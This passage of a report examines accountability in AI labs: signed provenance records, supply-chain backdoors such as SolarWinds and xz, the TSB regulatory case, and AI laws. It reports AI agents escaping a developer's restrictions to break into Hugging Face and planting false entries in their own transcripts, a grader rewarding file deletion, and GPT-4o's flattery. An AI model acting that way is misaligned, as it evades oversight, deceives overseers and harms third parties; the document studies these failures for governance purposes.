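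| Training run, 7be0 | Code, settings and the hash of each grader | a41c | Which scoring rules shaped the weights? |
| Checkpoint, c9d2 | Hash of the saved weights and the point in training | 7be0 | Which run produced these weights? |
| Test report, 15fa | Scores and hashes of the transcripts | c9d2 | Did anyone test this version, and what did they find? |
| System prompt, e830 | Hash of the text, its author and its approver | 15fa | What standing instructions did the model have? |
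| Deployment, 4d76 | Servers, start time, tool permissions and hash of the weights in use | e830 | Which version answered this customer? |

An investigator would work backwards:

1. The deployment log shows which server handled the request, and the deployment record shows what that server was running. The investigator hashes the weights on the server to confirm that they match.
2. The system prompt record leads to the exact text in force that day, which does not mention deleting files.
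3. The test report leads to a transcript in which the assistant emptied a folder. The lab therefore had a warning before the release.
4. The checkpoint record leads to the training run, whose earlier checkpoints can show roughly when the deletions began.
5. The training record lists a grader that gave extra credit for a tidy folder.

This identifies the grader as a possible cause of the deletion but does not prove it. To test this, the lab could train a small model without the rule and compare it with one trained with the rule, as xAI did when it removed parts of Grok's instructions to find what had caused its offensive posts.

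The investigator could then search forwards for every other checkpoint trained with the same grader, including any that are easy to miss, like the one OpenAI found late. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025), a Google security engineer, described a similar search as a goal for future tools, which would find models trained on a poisoned dataset.

The chain also makes a cover-up difficult. If someone removed the grader from the training record after the incident, that record's hash would no longer be 7be0 and the checkpoint record would point to nothing. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite and re-sign the four later records. Divided custody helps prevent this, because no one team can do it alone if different teams hold the signing keys.

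One missing record can seriously hinder an investigation. Without the training record, the dataset record might still be valid, but nothing would connect it to the checkpoint. Without the deployment record, the investigator would not know which checkpoint to start from or when a setting had changed. The Houston hospital also could not establish when a setting had changed. A lab can prevent such gaps by configuring its servers to load only models and prompts that have valid records.

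### Model signing and component lists in 2025 and 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing software lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the whole list. One signature can therefore cover the weights, configuration files and datasets.

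Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and the AI company Cohere have also adopted the method. OpenSSF has experimented with it on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

The coalition describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a signature shows who released a model and that nobody has altered it since. The middle level links each signed model to the models it came from, and the highest adds signed details of how the developer made and tested the model. The six-record chain would need the highest level, but most adoption announced so far seems to be at the lowest. OpenSSF only recently started a group on provenance across the whole development process.

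A signature protects people only if somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures when servers download a model is still manual. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which an attacker can change without invalidating the signature. Similarly, a signature on Grok's weights alone would have remained valid through all the prompt changes of 2025.

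People who run open models on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature does not cover this new file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one quantized format on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly and check it against the original weights.

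That result is less serious than it sounds, because the format has no field for the compiler and chip settings that Liu and Tsai required. They also tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, one of them a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. The problem therefore looks fixable with better records, at least for recent files; an older release they tried did not match.

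A software bill of materials is a simpler kind of record. It lists the parts of a program, so a company like Equifax can look up which of its systems contain a faulty part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official US support for including AI models in these lists back to 2023.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what a component list for an AI system should contain, including hashes of the models and datasets, the earlier models that a model was built from, and the signature of whoever compiled the list. The guidance is voluntary, and the group warns that a list is "not sufficient" by itself to improve security. The guidance has no separate entry for a system prompt or for the person who approved a release. So far, government guidance on these lists has been more visible than companies' use of them.

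### Valid signatures on malicious software

SolarWinds, a US company, sold a network-management program called Orion to businesses and government agencies. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had malware on the system that built Orion. When a build began, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and it restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, though the attackers broke into far fewer of them.

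The signature on the SolarWinds file was genuine and correctly showed that SolarWinds had released it. The attackers did not need the signing key, because SolarWinds signed the file for them, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys. Sigstore's short-lived keys would not have stopped the attack. A build service at SLSA's L3 might have, since it is meant to resist tampering during a build, unless the attackers had taken over the service itself.

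Another defence is to build the program twice on separate systems and compare the hashes. A file swapped on only one system would produce a mismatch. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass this kind of test. Labs could do the same for quantization, but it would be impractical for training a frontier model. A second training run would cost too much, and small differences in rounding would probably lead to different weights anyway.

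The xz backdoor of 2024 came from a trusted contributor rather than a compromised build system. xz Utils is a set of compression tools used in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and then released two versions with a hidden way into other people's computers. Jia Tan was authorized to publish these versions and signed them with their own key.

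Part of the attack was in the released package but missing from the public source code, so comparing the two could have exposed that part. The rest was in the source, disguised as test files, and a maintainer could have put the whole attack there. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Perfect records would have led investigators to Jia Tan's account, but nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

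A lab knows who its employees are, so it would have less trouble with false identities. But an employee with permission to change a grader can still make a harmful change, and its record will look the same as that of a good one. The usual protection is to have a second person review the change, and the lab then needs some evidence that the review happened.

### Whether anyone checked the work

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, August 2026), a study of software written with AI agents, notes that in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore can establish which identity carried out a step, but not that a person reviewed the change. The study collected 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents. They cover four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the controls GitHub offers over their work, and include 18 policy documents from seven providers.

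They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, proposing it, running automatic checks, reviewing, approving, merging it into the main code and deploying it. For each event they asked about five dimensions of accountability:

- **Authority:** who may act.
- **Execution:** who acted, and under which recorded identity.
- **Verification:** who has to check the work, and whether the software forces them to.
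- **Consequence:** whether the contract makes the provider or the user responsible.
- **Record:** what evidence remains, and for how long.

Several providers' terms require users to check what an agent produces. But across all 36 combinations of tool and event, Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record of a user's check. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it. It keeps the entry for 180 days. These limits may matter less in practice, because GitHub also displays reviews on the page for the proposed change.

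Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, yet Cursor also offers a feature that evaluates and approves low-risk changes itself, up to a risk limit the user sets. The approval record, as documented, does not show whether the feature or a person made the judgement. GitHub announced a similar option in September. Both features are off until the customer turns them on.

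Software can force a check, but usually only if the customer wants it to. Customers had to turn on, could turn off or might be allowed to bypass 13 of the 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check has happened. None of the 18 policy documents mentioned any of the nine events in its software sense, and the contract terms that assigned responsibility did so for the agent's output as a whole rather than for individual steps.

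The study covers what companies publish, not what their customers do. Its findings about missing documentation need some caution, because other readers refuted five of the eight original claims that something was undocumented. The findings that were not refuted are consistent with some evidence from practice cited by Farrag and Saber, in which other researchers inspected 717 agent-written changes by hand and found explicit reviewer involvement in only 15.4% of those that developers had accepted. Reviewers may have read some of the other accepted changes carefully without leaving a comment.

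A lab could ask reviewers to sign a short statement of what they checked. Some would sign without reading, but they could not later say the review had been somebody else's job. A signed statement for Grok's prompt in February 2025 would have shown whether a reviewer had approved the line about Musk and Trump.

A signature can help a company show that someone else altered its model, but if the unaltered model caused the harm, the signature is evidence that the company released it. The Coalition for Secure AI is therefore wrong to say that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails.

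*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating attestations as proof of human authority or of a system's safety. In the case of the deleted folder, the six records could identify who wrote the grader, who ran the tests and who approved the prompt, but not an executive who had decided that nobody needed to read test reports before a launch, since that decision is not a step in making the model. Provenance can show a forum who did what, but somebody still has to decide, through the law, a contract or the lab's own rules, who must answer to it.

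## TSB's fined executive and the legal duties of AI developers

Since March 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to record in advance which executive is responsible for each part of the business. A regulator can fine an executive who did not take reasonable steps to keep their part of the bank within the rules. In 2023, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the retail bank TSB, over a 2018 computer migration that cut many customers off from their accounts.

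The main rules for frontier AI developers are the EU's code of practice, the state laws in California and New York, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. They put duties on companies or, at most, on functions within them, rather than on individuals. They also apply inconsistently to models that a lab uses only internally, and the Hugging Face break-in began with such a model.

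### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The regime was a response to the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to decisions that everyone had made together. Parliament's remedy resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance:

- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. The regulator has to approve the person before they take the job.
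- The bank keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. An area that nobody answers for should show up as a gap.
- Each senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank complies with the regulator's rules.

An executive can delegate work but still has to answer for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, wrote in its *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

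The test is whether the executive acted reasonably, so a bank can have a serious failure without any senior manager having broken a rule. The law as first passed would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament changed this in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that a manager did not take them.

### TSB's move to a new computer system

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which bid for TSB in 2015, wanted to move TSB to a British version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run the new system. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB in October 2015, so he was supervising a supplier he had recently run.

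TSB's documents clearly made him responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would make its services unstable. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the bank had recorded who was responsible for which part, a record that usually doesn't exist when two doctors receive the same test result.

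The supply chain was harder to oversee. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, 11 of them for critical or important functions, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work. In October 2017 TSB's board learned from a risk report that the bank still could not understand its exposure to these suppliers. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had moved to the new system early, and all had run into problems. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

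The decisive exchanges took place in April 2018:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–5 April | SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready, and three did so by the next day. |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident about the migration, although some tests were unfinished. |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier replied. TSB's board met the same day to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. |
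| 17 April | The remaining tests finished. Abarca attested that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". |
| 18 April | The board received a 972-page memo recommending the migration. |
| 20–22 April | TSB moved to the new system, which made a return to the old one practically impossible. |

The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The PRA says the disruption affected 1.9 million of TSB's about 5.2 million customers and that TSB took at least eight months to resolve it.

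SABIS's letter reported on completed tests, but it was also partly a statement of what SABIS expected to happen. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations listed tasks or tests still to be done, and Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the board decided. The letter was in an online evidence store but not in the board's papers, so the directors had only his one-paragraph assurance. In a separate statement, the Bank of England lists three failings: he did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier, did not ensure that it obtained enough evidence of readiness, and did not properly consider whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

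The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual pay of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines and £32.7 million in redress to customers, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

The case shows that when responsibility for a system is clearly assigned, a regulator can identify who must answer for its failure. GAO's account of Equifax, by contrast, did not identify the people responsible. But because the TSB case was settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The technical causes were mainly faults of configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA does not explain which of them a more sceptical executive would have discovered. Abarca had also been instrumental in postponing the project the previous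 autumn, so he did not simply push it through.

Clear assignments did not prevent the failure either. TSB had a risk department and internal auditors checking the business, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports.

Anthropic made a similar mistake when it assumed that an outside partner's test environment had no internet access. Under rules like the UK's, a regulator could have asked one named executive what they had done to check.

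### Whether the regime has worked

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020 and reported that most of the firms and senior managers it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because people may be reluctant to tell their regulator that its main reform has failed. The regime also began at every bank on the same day, so there were no similar British banks without it to compare against. The survey therefore cannot establish whether banks now have fewer failures.

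Penalties have been rare. The first big case came in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that regulators had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and it expected more fines within two years. Fines may be rare because executives have become more careful, or because it is hard to prove that they failed to take reasonable steps. The PRA fined Abarca almost five years after TSB's migration, and a delay like that weakens any deterrent.

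Critics also say that the regime leads executives to create documents mainly to protect themselves. TSB's migration gives the complaint some support. The heads of its business functions signed identical statements that their functions were ready, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The board's 972-page memo did not include the one letter that paragraph relied on. In 2025 the UK government proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden.

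Even so, being assigned responsibility means more for a senior manager at a bank than for a named GP in England, because the manager has staff and a budget and can be fined.

### What the EU expects of AI developers

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply.

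Under the code's safety chapter, a company should assign four jobs: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. A board committee might oversee the risk, and the head of research might manage it. To avoid a conflict of interest, the executive who monitors the work should not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.

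This is the closest any of the AI rules comes to a bank's responsibilities map, but the code assigns duties to functions and does not make the people who perform them personally liable. It also resembles the structure TSB already had in 2018, so a company could follow the code and still accept a supplier's letter without question.

The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the company should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It should keep its records of an incident for at least five years and its main safety documents for ten.

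According to the law firm Kennedys, the law behind the code entered into force in August 2025 and applies from August 2026, with some transitional exceptions. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company itself pays the fine.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check what they say.

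A company can break the law by failing to follow a framework it wrote itself. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI did this by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

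SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance but does not specify who must be in charge. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law imposes no general duty to keep training records or deployment logs, the records an investigator would need most. Each violation can cost the company up to $1 million, which is unlikely to worry a frontier lab much.

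As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows the same model as California's law and also places the duties on the company. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with a third in Illinois, as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

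### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems.

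The companies agreed dates in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards in place and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

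An auditor could provide the independent assurance that was missing when OpenAI's review excluded the company's safeguards and response. This depends on the contract, particularly on whether the auditor can choose its own questions and interview staff. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though with open questions.

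Both could prove right. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Until then, a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | Records to keep | Models used only inside the lab |
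|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet a law in force | Functions within the company | Incident records for five years, main safety documents for ten | Doubtful if the company never means to sell the model |
| SB 53 | In force | The company | Full versions of redacted documents for five years | Partly, through risk summaries and a narrow class of incidents |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The company | Much as in California | Much as in California |
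| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Functions within the company | None reported | Yes, during training as well as use |

### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face break-in

Most of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assess the incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident in the same way.

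Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm, such as an injury. The highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

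Arnold and Llerena find each condition arguable. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The condition about the test's purpose is probably satisfied, because the test was meant to bring out hacking ability, not an attack on a real company. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, since stealing credentials and code falls far short of causing mass casualties.

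California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before the outside reviewers revealed that agents had planted false entries in their own transcripts. Those entries strengthen the case for deception but do little to show that the catastrophe condition was met, so officials might have reached the same conclusion in September.

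A spokesperson for the office said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because too many reports can overwhelm officials. But this incident was not routine, and the state learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

SB 53 does cover internal models through a separate reporting rule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the rule that a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" weakens the rule. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, if its duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements. A quarterly summary would also have been too slow to help Hugging Face.

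Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little about who was responsible. The laws require little more than the date and a short description, so OpenAI could have complied without revealing which team saw the message board in late May. The state may pass on even less, because SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) bars officials from including trade secrets or details that would weaken a company's security in their reports to the legislature and the governor.

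OpenAI's duty to report under EU law is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market, so it probably excludes the research model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, and a break-in at another company appears to be the kind of cybersecurity breach the code covers. If so, the duty to report would have depended on the small minority of agents that ran on a released model.

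The accord comes closest to covering what happened, because it applies during training and calls on companies to ensure that their models do not access systems in unintended ways. However, OpenAI signed it two months after the incident, and the accord does not require anyone to notify a victim or a public authority.

OpenAI has asked California to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, but the late-May warning might not, because as far as anyone has disclosed, the agents had bypassed only OpenAI's own controls by then.

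The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In November, Ziosi's list of things California needed to do still included getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

Arnold and Llerena go further and suggest requiring companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures in models that are not public. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency. They would also give authorities the power to investigate, which would let an official ask who had received the warning in May.

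### Company liability and personal duties

The best argument for holding only the company liable is that it can pay. Abarca's annual salary would have covered about 2% of the redress that TSB's customers received. The company also cannot escape liability by dismissing an employee, as Equifax tried to do, and a victim does not need to know which team made the mistake. US law may already support claims against the company. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, argues that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to what its AI agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not reach that far.

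Personal penalties can also make people less candid. If an engineer reports a strange message board, an executive who fears a fine may want a lawyer to see the report first. This matters more at an AI lab than at a bank, because the lab is still learning which behaviour is dangerous and depends on staff to mention things that may turn out to be harmless.

One argument for personal duties is that shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who approved a risky test may lose nothing and may have moved to another company by the time an investigation ends. Company liability also gives senior staff little reason to find out about problems below them. A duty to take reasonable steps makes ignorance a poor excuse, since a regulator can ask why the executive did not know. It also helps before an incident, because someone has to accept each responsibility in writing, which reveals any areas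 that nobody wants.

The two kinds of liability can apply together. At TSB, the regulators fined the bank first and the executive four months later. The UK also confines the heaviest duties to senior managers, so an engineer who spots a problem has little to fear from reporting it. This makes a narrow personal duty more attractive than a general threat to punish whoever made a mistake.

The AI industry is less ready for such a duty than banking was. The PRA could compare Abarca's conduct with what it expected of a bank's chief information officer, and it had published guidance on supervising suppliers. There is no similar consensus on how long an executive at an AI developer may let a test run after an alert, or how much evidence they need before restarting it. The minimum standards due in January 2027 could start to establish one, although the companies that would have to meet them are also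 writing them.

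## What the cases share and how a lab could assign responsibility

A regulator can judge whether an executive took reasonable steps only if it knows what that executive controlled. TSB had a written record of this, but a comparison of nine cases shows that it mostly remains unclear at the AI labs.

| Case | Who held the artifact? | Who saw the warning? | Who could stop the harm? | Who had to answer? | Did the record reveal the cause? |
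|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Training staff had the reward records, security responders the alerts | An internal team in May, on-call staff in June | Unclear | The company, now under subpoena | Yes for the agents, poorly for staff decisions |
| Anthropic's serving faults, 2025 | Serving engineers, who could read few conversations | Users | Unclear | The company, to its customers | Yes, after weeks |
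| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | Staff who could edit the live prompt | Users | Unclear | The company, which blamed individuals | The edits, but not who had made them possible |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Staff who set the reward signals | Expert testers | Whoever approved the launch | The company | Largely |
| Google's misapplied penalty | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The company, by choice | Yes, with the help of a comparison run |
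| Houston scans | Both clinicians had the report | One or both of them | Either of them | Not studied | Who opened each alert, but not why nobody acted |
| Houston screening tests | The laboratory had the results | Laboratory staff | The patient's doctor, who got no alert | Nobody identified | The wrong setting, but not its date or author |
| Equifax, 2017 | Technology staff ran the portal | More than 400 people, but not those who patched it | Technology staff | The company and an executive it dismissed | Mostly, from intact logs |
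| TSB, 2018 | A supplier, SABIS | Carlos Abarca and, in part, the board | The board | The bank, then Abarca | Yes |

### Patterns and exceptions

In all five AI cases, outsiders still don't know which role could have stopped the harm. The companies describe in detail what their software did and say much less about what their staff decided. They usually respond as a company, but xAI and Equifax each blamed one person for a failure that other people's decisions had made possible.

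Warnings usually reached somebody, but that person often lacked a fact another team had. OpenAI's responders knew about the damaged package service but not what the model had learned from it. Equifax's security staff knew that Struts had a flaw but not where the company was running it. The Houston technicians did not know that the doctors had received nothing.

Better communication would not have prevented every failure, though. OpenAI launched GPT-4o although the testers' doubts about it were already known. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests, nobody had read the transcripts, so there was no warning to pass on. TSB's migration failed even though the bank had assigned responsibility clearly.

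The comparison also leaves out labs with equally muddled roles that happened to avoid an incident, and labs whose clear roles prevented one. It can suggest where responsibility becomes unclear, but not how much divided custody raises the risk of an incident.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

A lab could make one executive accountable for each model, from its training until its retirement. Outsiders would know whom to ask, and the executive could not leave a hard decision to a colleague. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risk between several executives, because this can dilute it. But no executive can follow thousands of graders, checkpoints and settings, and some artifacts serve several models at once. Three executives might be responsible for a fault in a shared routing program, or none might be. England's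 named GPs also show that a title achieves little without time, information and control.

Giving each artifact its own owner would put responsibility closer to the people who understand that artifact. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing system Drupal, argues for this between companies. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if somebody has given the agent a suitable tool and somebody else has left the database open to it. Either of them could have prevented the loss. The same reasoning works for teams inside a lab, but harm can also come from artifacts in combination, as with GPT-4o, where each change looked fine to the people who tested it separately.

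A central incident team could combine what the owners know and respond at any hour, but it would start work only once somebody recognised an incident. It would also need people who understand training, or it might repair a server correctly but miss what the model is doing.

The remaining option, independent assurance, adds people who check whether everyone else's arrangements work. Banks and other large companies often organise this through the three lines model, which Schuett adapts to AI companies:

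- **First line:** researchers and product managers build the models and manage the risks. The lead of each research project has the lowest level of responsibility, and an executive such as the chief technology officer has the highest.
- **Second line:** risk, legal and compliance staff advise the first line and challenge it. A chief risk officer answers for the process as a whole.
- **Third line:** internal auditors check the work of the other two and report to the board.

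Schuett argues that the model could expose risks that nobody manages, including those that two teams each wrongly believe the other is handling. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used the model. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, and he reports the criticism that several layers of control can leave nobody really in charge. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. TSB had a risk department and internal auditors, but its board still relied on one executive's paragraph about a supplier.

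Auditors are most useful to directors who cannot easily check what managers tell them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of audit can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. An engineer who fears a manager's retaliation could also go to the auditors. However, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

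In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a permanent head of audit inside the lab who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive files can then stay with employees. Annual audits are standard elsewhere, but with a major model release about every 110 days, the pace they cite, three releases could pass between audits. They suggest annual reviews of things that change slowly, such as decision rights, and automatic checks of things like access controls. After an incident, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

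Gomez and colleagues also explain why auditors need interviews and incident records as well as policies. An escalation policy covers only what staff are supposed to do with a warning, so to find out what they actually do, an auditor has to pick some old alerts and ask the people who received them how they responded.

### What the labs have published about their own roles

OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before advising whether the model is safe enough to deploy. This is a clear route for a launch decision, but "leadership" is not a person whom a forum can question. According to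 *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI also did not name the group's members when it published the framework, though a spokesperson said who led it.

OpenAI has an emergency response plan. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains that the plan covers how to judge the severity of a possible incident and which teams to notify, and it lists employees among those who may raise one. The company therefore had a documented way to report such a concern at about the time an internal team noticed the message board, but the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July.

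OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This need not weaken oversight if each duty has a new owner, but duties are easy to lose in a reorganisation, and an outsider cannot tell whether any were lost here.

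Anthropic comes closer to naming one accountable person. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of carrying out the policy, approving relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, and making sure the work has enough resources. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the post to the first version of the policy.

The officer and the chief executive jointly approve each report on a model's risks, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so a misleading one would have many potential critics.

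The policy also includes safeguards in case the officer is at fault. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and they must be able to report it to another executive who does not work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

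This arrangement is the most developed of the three, but it was designed for catastrophic risk and might not cover a fault like those of August 2025. The officer's listed duties do not include ordering an emergency stop, although Anthropic presents the list as incomplete. OpenAI's newer paging rule is more specific about who may end a test at night.

As of 2024, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles, according to Schuett. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has internal auditors, but in his earlier paper Schuett thought audit teams at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. Both descriptions may be out of date.

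A lab can have a risk committee without naming who is responsible for each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 90% for having a management committee on risk and 0% for naming an owner for each risk. Setting up a committee is easier than naming owners because nobody has to accept a risk personally.

### A combined design

The four structures have different weaknesses, so a lab could combine them. Artifact owners would provide knowledge, an executive would provide authority, and an incident team would respond quickly. Auditors would check that the arrangement worked. The design below is untested as a whole, and its time limits are suggestions.

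A lab could start assigning responsibility by keeping a register of artifacts. Each entry would give the artifact's location and hash, what it came from, which models use it, who can read, change or delete it, and who owns it. If an owner leaves, the entry would pass to an executive until someone else accepts it in writing. The register would also cover parts the lab did not make.

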